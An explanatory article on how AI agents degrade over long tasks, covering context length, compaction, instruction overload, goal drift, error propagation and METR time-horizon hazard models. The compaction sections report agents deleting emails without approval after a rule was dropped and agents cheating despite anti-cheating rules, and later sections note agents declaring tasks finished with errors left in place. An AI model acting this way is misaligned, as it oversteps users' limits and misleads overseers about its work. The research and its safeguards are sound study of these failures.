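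Most of the reasoning that disappears is checking. With the Shakespeare extract in its context, Qwen3-32B wrote 12% less reasoning before its first candidate answer and 36% less after it. To test whether the context itself suppresses checking, Rodionov and colleagues took solutions that the model had written with irrelevant text in its context, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. It finished its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front. With the Shakespeare, it wrote "wait", which often begins a recheck, half as often. The unfinished solutions were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the context. The model also reported the highest level of confidence in 41% of these solutions without the extra text and in 85% with it.

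Asking for more effort did little to help. A prompt demanding maximum effort lengthened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by about 14%, but with that prompt, its reasoning was still 51% shorter when the problem followed a Shakespeare extract than when the problem appeared alone. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of Gemma's reasoning raised its score from 67.0% to 68.3% with the extract in place. Removing the extract as well raised the score to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone.

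Shorter reasoning explains only part of the loss. Rodionov and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 3 7B on problems surrounded by irrelevant text. When a problem followed 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, the trained model wrote nearly as much reasoning as it did for the problem alone, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.8%. The models in these experiments are also somewhat less capable than frontier models, and filler such as Shakespeare is unrelated to the maths problem that follows it. Real agent sessions contain text such as build logs, which are at least partly relevant to the task, and nobody has yet shown how large the effect is with that kind of text.

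### How compaction drops a standing rule

Shortening the context helps with all of these problems, and a harness has to do it anyway when the window fills up. The usual method is compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how it works in most coding agents:

1. After each turn, the harness compares the number of tokens in the context with a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the window.
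2. Once the context reaches the threshold, the harness asks the model to summarise its work so far.
3. The harness discards the conversation and opens a fresh context with the system prompt (its own standing instructions), the summary and a request to continue.
4. The agent works from the summary until the context fills up again, and the next summary builds on the previous one.

Suppose the developer wrote "ask before deleting anything" in the first message of the morning. At noon the context fills up, and the model writes this summary:

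> The goal is to build the program, categorise 100 products and fix the date bug. The build is finished and 60 products are categorised. The disk is almost full, mostly with old sales exports. The next step is to free up space, then continue from product 61.

All of this is accurate and enough to continue the work, but the rule is missing. The next step is to free up space, so the assistant deletes the old exports without asking and has no way of knowing that it has broken a rule.

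Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran an experiment very close to this. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". After the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message such as "continue" prompted the agent to go on. The agent never deleted an email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

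The message to continue came only after compaction and may have encouraged some deletions, so a comparison among the 100 sessions is more informative. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary omitted the rule, but in only two of the 25 where the summary kept it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar result from 1,323 runs with seven models. Agents broke a rule 38% of the time when compaction had dropped it, and never when the summary kept it.

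### How often rules survive

Wang and colleagues then placed standing rules in many other histories, mostly of about 100,000 tokens, and checked whether the summary still contained them. On average, 17% of the rules survived. Salle and colleagues looked at 44 real coding sessions from a public dataset, in which users had stated 269 requirements before a compaction, and found that 81% of the requirements survived.

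The gap is smaller than it looks. Most of Wang and colleagues' summarisers were open-weight models, and some of their histories were artificial. They built each chat history from 128 separate conversations on average, with the rule in the first message, and almost no rules survived in those histories. The 269 requirements in the real sessions also included descriptions of what to build, which compaction rarely drops. Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6% of these descriptions, but far more of the instructions like "ask before deleting": 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

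Salle and colleagues think that models leave rules out of their summaries because they keep what they need to continue the task, and they can continue without the rules. Models dropped rules even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. In one benchmark, where agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code, the task states three rules against cheating. The average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Across models, about 0.9 rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth. A lost rule rarely comes back, because each summary builds on the one before. Some of the increase may also come from the mix of models, because the ones that compact most often contribute most of the later summaries.

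(These losses did not explain the cheating that Salle and colleagues observed. It began before the first compaction, and they suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it.)

Benchmark scores barely reflect any of this. When Salle and colleagues raised the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, the average number of compactions in GPT-5.4's runs fell from at least 15 to two or fewer. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.6 did measurably worse with more compactions. In these benchmarks the goal never changes and the work is saved in files, so an agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading them, but it couldn't recover a rule that the user mentioned once in conversation that way.

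Summarizing the context can still make an agent's work worse when the agent uses an older model or a smaller model writes the summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers with the lowest threshold and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the same benchmark fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's score was unaffected. The comparison covers only three papers with two runs each, but it suggests developers should test a summary method with the model that will use it.

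### Keeping rules outside the summary

The most direct remedy is to keep the rules as written instead of summarising them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any standing rule into a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. More than 90% of the rules survived in each of their three settings. They also asked a model given the summaries to choose between two actions, one of which broke the rule. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with ordinary summaries and 93% to 96% of the time with the list attached. Chen found that keeping a rule's original wording in the context brought violations back to zero, using about 47 tokens.

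Users without such a list can still state rules late in the session, repeat them or mark them as important, each of which helped rules survive summarisation in Wang and colleagues' tests. Marking a rule as important raised the survival rate from 9% to 22% in one comparison and from 24% to 38% in another, so most rules were still lost. Summaries of short histories kept far more rules, with the best summarisers keeping about 90% in agent sessions of 10,000 tokens.

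Another option is to let the agent search its history. OpenAI says each compaction can leave out details such as why a fix failed, and it has introduced an experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and gains more from its own notes than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Searching the history should help when an agent detects that something is missing, such as the result of an earlier test. It is less likely to help with a forgotten rule, because nothing prompts the agent to look for it. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, saving the full history to a file did not improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it.

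An agent can break a rule even when the rule is still in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the email rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The summary sometimes described the task as deleting emails, which may have outweighed the reminder. For actions that can't be undone, such as deletion, having the harness block the command until the user confirms is safer because the block doesn't depend on the context.

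### Following many instructions at once

A list of preserved rules grows during a session, and models follow long lists less reliably. The largest test of this is IFScale, by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), which gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a particular keyword in a piece of writing. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises the results as showing that the strongest models' performance held steady up to a certain number of rules and then declined sharply.

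IFScale found that threshold by asking models to include keywords, which is one of the easiest kinds of rule to follow. A model may reach its limit much sooner with harder rules. Harada and colleagues found that GPT-4o included required keywords 98% of the time when that was the only instruction, but met a specific character count only 62% of the time.

In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) tested up to ten instructions at a time and found that conflicts between instructions, which are more common in longer lists, account for an important part of the decline. No model, whatever its capacity, can completely follow both an instruction to keep a reply short and another to explain in full. They built a tool that scores the conflict in a list so that developers can find such clashes. They also added a step that improves the response after the model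 has written it, which raised the share of instructions followed by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten.

Agents usually get their rules and tool descriptions in long system prompts. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark based on such prompts, found that performance generally fell as instructions grew longer or included more constraints. It recommends splitting a task into parts with shorter instructions.

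Techzine's *AI agents quickly become overwhelmed by tasks* describes an early test, run in 2025 by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. LangChain gave an email assistant 30 scheduling tasks, ran each three times, and then added unrelated areas of responsibility, such as human resources and legal compliance, with their own instructions and tools. GPT-4o's success rate on scheduling fell to 2% once the assistant had seven or more areas. Llama-3.3-70B failed every time because it never called the tool for sending email. Each new area added instructions, tools and length together, so the test cannot show which of them lowered performance. Today's models are also far stronger than the ones LangChain used.

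### Drifting from the goal

An agent can also move away from its instructions while they are still in its context, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) showed that this can happen over long contexts when something in the environment pushes the agent towards a different goal.

*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off as conversations got longer, in both artificial and realistic conversations. The paper explains this with a simple model in which earlier influences fade over time. For example, if each turn adds two units of drift and a tenth of the existing drift fades per turn, the total settles at 20 units, where the gain and loss are equal. Reminding the model of its goal lowered the level at which drift settled. This is encouraging for long conversations, but an agent whose drift is stable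 may still do serious damage if one wrong action is enough to cause it.

Recent models resist pressure to abandon their goals better than older ones. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managed a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise profits, and recent models largely kept to that goal even when the simulation pushed them towards another. They were much less reliable when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, and often continued in the wrong direction. Agents can have similar trouble with their own earlier errors. A developer who starts a job with a cheap model and later switches to a stronger one may do better to give the new model the original instructions and the files, without the conversation.

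## Errors that lead to more errors in long runs

Suppose the developer's assistant misreads a $120 price in the sales file as $1,200. It may then add up the month's revenue correctly but still report the wrong total, because the error has carried into a later step, which is called propagation. The assistant may also become more likely to misread the next price because its context now contains its own mistake, an effect researchers call self-conditioning. Propagation can ruin a long run even at a constant error rate, while self-conditioning causes excess loss by raising the error rate.

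The two are hard to tell apart in the log of a failed run, which simply shows one thing going wrong after another.

### Planting mistakes in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a simple task to separate them. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers from −99 to 99 to common words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

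If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, its chance of a flawless run falls to s after about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. A model that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693. Five of the seven models were almost perfect on the first step. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a flawless run within 15 turns, which works out at an average of about 95% per step.

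Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so errors carried over from earlier totals can't explain the fall. The cause could be the growing context or the mistakes in it.

They therefore replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, a drop since the first turn must come from length. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes are responsible, because the length is the same. They found both effects. Length affected larger models less, and three models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was correct. But their accuracy still fell steadily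 as the share of wrong answers rose.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A model trained to continue text plausibly will pick up the pattern in a list of sums, whether the sums are correct or wrong. Larger models are better at picking up patterns, so there's little reason to expect size alone to help.

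### Why reasoning helps

With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Reinforcement learning could explain this, since it rewards a model for getting the task right rather than for continuing the text. It could also be because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh.

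An ordinary model asked to work step by step still lost accuracy as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues tried removing the earlier reasoning from these models' histories as well, but the models then stopped reasoning, so the test did not show which explanation is right.

Telling models to recheck the previous total before each step helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled up their context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but this is possible only because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that a value carried forward in this way is a weak point. Inserted blocks of text did far more harm to a counter that the model rewrote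 at every step than to its work on each item.

Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in a single response. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers from the dictionary with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and current agents nearly always reason before they act, so self-conditioning may now be much weaker than the original experiment suggests. The evidence for this is narrow, though, because the planted-error test included reasoning models only from the Qwen3 family. An agent that has spent an hour editing files also can't work everything out again from the start, as it can with a sum.

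Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that need tools and web searches), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled it. In these, the agent kept repeating a mistake or built new plans on it. But an agent may repeat a mistake simply because the task is too hard for it, whether or not it can see its first attempt. Unlike the planted-error experiment, the notes on failed runs can't rule out that explanation.

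### Mistakes that remain in the world

If seeing mistakes causes more mistakes, a harness could remove them from the history. That works for a running total, which exists only in the conversation. But if the assistant has already saved a wrong price to the sales file, deleting the mistake from the conversation doesn't correct the file.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested how editing an agent's history after an error affects what happens next. Their agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up the right value for each slot and saving it. The team froze 319 runs just after an agent had saved a wrong value, edited the history in different ways, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The team checked up to three slots that still needed the right value.

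| Change to the history | Checked slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A neutral note added | 51% |
| A note that identifies the mistake and gives the correct value | 66% |
| The wrong action rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The last two versions both contain the correct value, but the rewritten history makes the slot look finished, while the note shows that the work still needs fixing. In 272 of the 319 runs, the slot with the mistake was one of those checked, so much of the gain from the note may come from repairing that one slot. The experiment is therefore better evidence about fixing an old error than about avoiding new ones. The model may also have given the two corrections different amounts of attention because the note came from the user and the rewritten value appeared in the agent's own action.

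In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the state of the data as well as the agent's history. They froze agents working with everyday apps just after the agents had changed some data. When the team undid the change, 28% of runs succeeded if the history still contained the message confirming it, compared with 45% if the message reported a failure. When the team left the change in place, 49% of runs succeeded with the accurate success message and 38% with the false failure message. A harness that repairs an agent's history should also repair the files, or at least leave a note describing what is still wrong.

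Agents often don't notice such mistakes themselves. The frozen grids came from a set of 1,350 runs. The agents declared 1,074 of these runs finished, but in 393 of those, the grid still held a wrong value that the agent had written and been told was saved.

Once a wrong value is in place, agents tend to keep it. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) planted a wrong name in messages that agents passed along a chain, and the name survived three more handovers in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the message format. Correct names survived about as often, so the agents were copying reliably, and nothing else in the messages could have revealed the error.

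In data analysis, this kind of propagation may be more common than forgetting. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) classified agents' failures in long analysis sessions and found that errors specific to long sessions made up 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi K2.6. In the largest group, the agent did the current step correctly but started from a wrong earlier result. Failures to recall earlier information were less common. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how such errors persist. An agent builds on the wrong column or a faulty diagnosis, and when something looks wrong, it patches the latest result instead of rechecking the assumption behind it.

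### Documents that get worse with each edit

Propagation can also damage a document that a user keeps sending back for more changes. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark from Microsoft Research that covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounting ledgers to sheet music. Checking long edits normally requires a correct version to compare with. They avoided this by pairing every edit with its reverse:

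1. The model receives a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, along with some related files it doesn't need, and makes a substantial change. In one example, it splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives the result and an instruction to undo the change, here by merging the files back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the outcome with the original document. A perfect model would return the same content.
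4. The next pair of edits starts from whatever the model returned, and the process continues for ten pairs, or 20 edits.

The comparison ignores differences that don't matter. For recipes, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it considerably. The table shows how much of the original content remained for four of the 19 models, and how many runs included at least one pair of edits that lowered the score by 10 points or more.

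| | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a loss of 10+ points in one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

Individual documents mostly stayed intact for several rounds and then lost a lot at once, although the averages look like a slow, steady decline. These large losses accounted for about 80% of all the damage. The stronger models also tended to alter content rather than delete it, which is harder for a user to notice than a missing section.

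The damage builds up over the run, but not at an increasing rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.2 points in the first pair of edits and an average of 1.8 in each of the next nine pairs. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first pair and an average of 2.5 in each of the next nine. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7%, with most of the loss in the first half. The loss may slow because the documents a model handles worst are damaged early and have less left to lose. The edits also repeat, so some parts that a particular edit tends to break are already broken. Each edit took place in a new session, so the model never saw its earlier mistakes as part of a conversation, and the test can't show the kind of self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

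After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those of about 10,000. Leaving out the unneeded files raised its score on the standard test from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving it tools to edit files and run code lowered the score to 68.3%, although Laban and colleagues used a basic harness and the model still wrote out many of the files itself.

The type of document matters even more. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, while even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can add checks between edits. The models tested date from March 2026 at the latest. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and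 GPT-5.4, so current models may well do better than the table suggests. Users still have reason to compare versions after each major edit, because a single bad edit causes most of the loss and every later edit starts from the damaged copy.

### Success on longer tasks

If errors lead to more errors, success should fall faster on longer tasks than a constant error rate predicts. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) conclude in *Beyond pass@1* that it does. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, sorted them by how long a person would need, and ran ten open-weight models three times on each, with and without an added memory. The study covers 23,392 runs. The table shows results without the memory. The last three columns give the "graceful degradation score", a form of partial credit that measures the weighted share of a task's parts that the agent completed.

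| Time a person would need | Mean success | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Success falls at first but rises slightly for the longest tasks. Each row contains different tasks, so the rows differ in more than length. A short software task might be to fix one function, while a very long one might be to move a program from Python 2 to Python 3. Human time is also a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length need 15 to 25. This may be why the document scores hardly change.

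Khanal and colleagues treat a long task as four short ones to show that success falls faster than a constant error rate predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, on long ones, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. GLM-4.5 Air also did worse than predicted, but the other eight models did better. DeepSeek V3, for example, scored 84.8% against a prediction of 74%. On medium tasks, treated as two short ones, six of the ten models did worse than predicted. The multipliers of two and four are also arbitrary, since the long tasks take a person at least six times as long as the short ones, and a larger multiplier would lower the predictions further.

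Khanal and colleagues also found that more agents failed before finishing the first part of a task as tasks got longer. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. The long tasks are more likely to be harder from the beginning, because an agent that fails at the start has had little time to make earlier errors. Khanal and colleagues instead take the rise as a sign that errors build on one another.

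Two of their other measures are also less informative than they seem. The variance amplification factor divides the variance in success on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. It exceeded 2.3 for the four best models, and Khanal and colleagues recommend choosing models with a high value. For pass-or-fail results, however, variance depends mostly on the success rate, p. It equals p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% on shorter tasks to 83.2% on longer ones, which alone would give a factor of about 2.4, close to the reported 2.6. A model that stayed at 94% would be the better choice, but its factor would be only 1.

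The meltdown onset point is meant to identify when an agent stops making sense and starts to loop or contradict itself. It uses entropy to measure how varied the agent's last five tool calls are, and reports a meltdown when the value exceeds 1.711 bits. An agent must use at least four different tools in five calls to exceed that threshold. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests would therefore count as melting down, while one that reads the same file five times would score zero. The harness also stopped any run in which the agent repeated an identical call three times within six steps. By this measure, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of very long tasks, and most of the weaker models never did. Khanal and colleagues conclude that strong models fail because they attempt more ambitious strategies, but the simpler explanation is that strong models use a wider range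 of tools.

The added memory did not help any of the ten models on the longer tasks. It let an agent write notes, which the harness then showed it on every turn. Partial credit fell by 0.14 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.13 for Mistral Small, by less for most of the others, and not at all for MiniMax M2.5. Khanal and colleagues count six models as harmed, although two of those lost 0.03, the same as DeepSeek V3, which they count as unaffected. The agents could still see their full history, so the notes mostly repeated it while using up steps and part of a limited token budget. The result is a good reason not to add notes by default, but it doesn't apply to an agent that has lost its earlier context and has only its notes.

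### Running a simulated business

A simulated business can test an agent for much longer, and a wrong belief can affect its decisions for weeks of simulated time. The best-known early example, *Vending-Bench* (2025), put an agent in charge of a vending machine for roughly 2,000 messages. Some runs were very successful, but every model also had runs that failed. The failures typically began with a mistaken belief, such as that an order had arrived when it had not. The agent then pursued something irrelevant, got stuck in a loop or gave up. Performance usually stalled well after the agent's context had filled up, so a full context did not seem to be the trigger.

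This pattern fits both propagation and self-conditioning, because the agent acted on a false belief and its context also held a growing record of its own confused behaviour. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is from 2024, so its breakdowns are weak evidence about current agents.

Later simulations make the job longer or more complicated. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a full simulated year and adds suppliers who try to exploit the agent, and its Arena version has several agents compete. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has an agent run up to four online stores. Most of these tests judge an agent mainly by how much money it makes. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that it is hard to tell from a final result why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent that sets slightly poor prices all year can end up with the same balance as one that does well for ten months and then stops ordering stock.

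Differences between repeated runs are more revealing, and *Vending-Bench* treats consistent results as one condition for calling the benchmark solved. But language models play the suppliers in both versions of Vending-Bench, so two runs can diverge even if the agent behaves identically. YC-Bench, which simulates a year at a startup, uses clients that follow fixed rules, so if only one of two runs ends in collapse, the difference comes from the agent.

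## Whether the risk of failure rises as a task goes on

Long contexts and earlier mistakes are reasons to expect an agent to become less reliable as it works. If it does, its hazard, which is the chance that it fails in the next stretch given that it hasn't failed so far, rises during the task. Suppose the developer gives the assistant a job that would take a person six hours. If the hazard rises, the last part of the job is the riskiest, and starting a fresh session halfway through might help. A constant hazard would make the job riskier than a shorter one only because the assistant has more time in which to fail.

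Most arguments about whether the risk of failure rises during a task rely on data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths. Researchers have used these data to argue that the risk stays constant, that it falls and that it rises.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates an agent's time horizon, the length of task it can do at a given success rate:

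1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times, a kind of average that limits the influence of very slow attempts, becomes the length of the task.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

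The curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls. With a horizon of eight hours and a β of 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so categorising the products in the sales file would not count as a long task, however many products there were. The human times come from people who know as little about the project as a new hire would, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

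Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). The length of task that frontier models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, but the models still do worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgement. The figures here come from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

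The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In May 2026, METR warned that its task suite at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the new suite adds much longer tasks. Cotra (2026), writing from inside METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the old suite gave Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That suite had few very long tasks, and the times humans would need for them were more often guesses than for shorter tasks.

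Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

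### From a constant hazard to a falling one

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord observed that a constant hazard explained METR's early results well, as Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Each additional h of human time halves the chance of success, where h is the 50% horizon. If S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), so the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human a little over two and a half hours.

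Ord abandoned this view in February 2026, shortly after Fergus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, known as a Weibull curve. It adds one number, κ, to the half-life formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

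The value of κ matters most for predictions far from the 50% horizon. The table shows predictions at three values of κ for an agent with an eight-hour horizon.

| | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 32-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 (constant hazard) | 2 hours 35 minutes | 7 minutes | 6% |
| κ = 0.9 | 2 hours 16 minutes | 4 minutes | 9% |
| κ = 0.6 | 1 hour 13 minutes | 25 seconds | 20% |

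With a lower κ, the agent does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more tasks, and these would have to be very short. Predictions about very high reliability therefore depend heavily on which curve a forecaster chooses.

METR's curve compares success on one-hour tasks with success on different tasks that take two hours. It doesn't follow agents through a task, so it doesn't show whether the hazard falls as a task goes on. If the hazard did fall, an agent that had got through the first few hours would be likely to finish.

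### How a mix of easy and hard tasks imitates a falling hazard

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and the hazard stays constant within each task, at 0.1 per hour for easy tasks and 1 per hour for hard ones. With a constant hazard of λ, the chance of getting through t hours is e^(−λt), so the agent gets through the first hour of 90% of the easy tasks and 37% of the hard ones, or 64% of all tasks.

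| Hours completed | Tasks with no failure so far | Share of these that are easy | Chance of getting through the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | 64% | 71% | 75% |
| 2 | 48% | 86% | 83% |

The risk of failure seems to fall from hour to hour, although it is constant within each task. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the tasks it is still working on later are mostly easy. An analyst who saw only that it completed 64% of one-hour tasks and 48% of two-hour tasks might conclude that agents become more reliable as a task goes on.

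Real tasks of similar length do differ this much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao shows that the problem is general. In a simulation with a constant hazard within every task and a wide spread of difficulty between tasks, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, even lower than the values Hamilton found for the best models. Zhao then asked which hazards could produce a given METR curve. Zhao's model assumes that each task has its own difficulty, that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, and that the hazard within a task follows a Weibull curve with exponent k. Any k of at least β can then produce a METR curve with steepness β. If β is 0.8, for example, a slightly falling hazard, a constant one and a steeply rising one can all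 produce the same curve. Each needs a different spread of difficulty, but the spread can't be inferred from the curve.

The curve can therefore never rule out a rising hazard. It rules out a falling hazard only if β is above 1, meaning that the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. The paper instead estimated the relationship from the data, and its estimates predicted held-out results better. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore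 much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This unevenness can also distort the apparent hazard. If a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one, success hardly falls between them, and the hazard per human minute looks very low in that range. This may reflect only how the tasks relate to human time. (For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measured human time and relied on an expert's value.)

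### What repeated runs add

METR's repeated runs contain information about differences in task difficulty that the curve leaves out. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent completes a one-hour task 64% of the time. If every one-hour task were equally difficult, two runs of the same task would both succeed 0.64², or about 40%, of the time. But the chance of two successes is 82% on the easy tasks and 14% on the hard ones, which averages 48%. An average above 40% shows that the tasks differ in difficulty.

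The 48% also equals the agent's success rate on two-hour tasks, and this is no coincidence. With a constant hazard, doing a one-hour task twice without failing carries the same risk as doing a two-hour task of the same difficulty once. Zhao extends this to other hazards. If a task of difficulty Z has a success rate of

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k),

where s only sets the unit of time, then the chance of two successes is

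p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k),

which is the success rate in one run of a task 2^(1/k) times as long. Because this holds for every difficulty, it also holds for the average over any mix. An analyst can measure how often two runs of a one-hour task both succeed, find the length at which a single run succeeds equally often, and calculate k.

| Hazard within a task | k | Length at which one run succeeds as often as two runs of a one-hour task |
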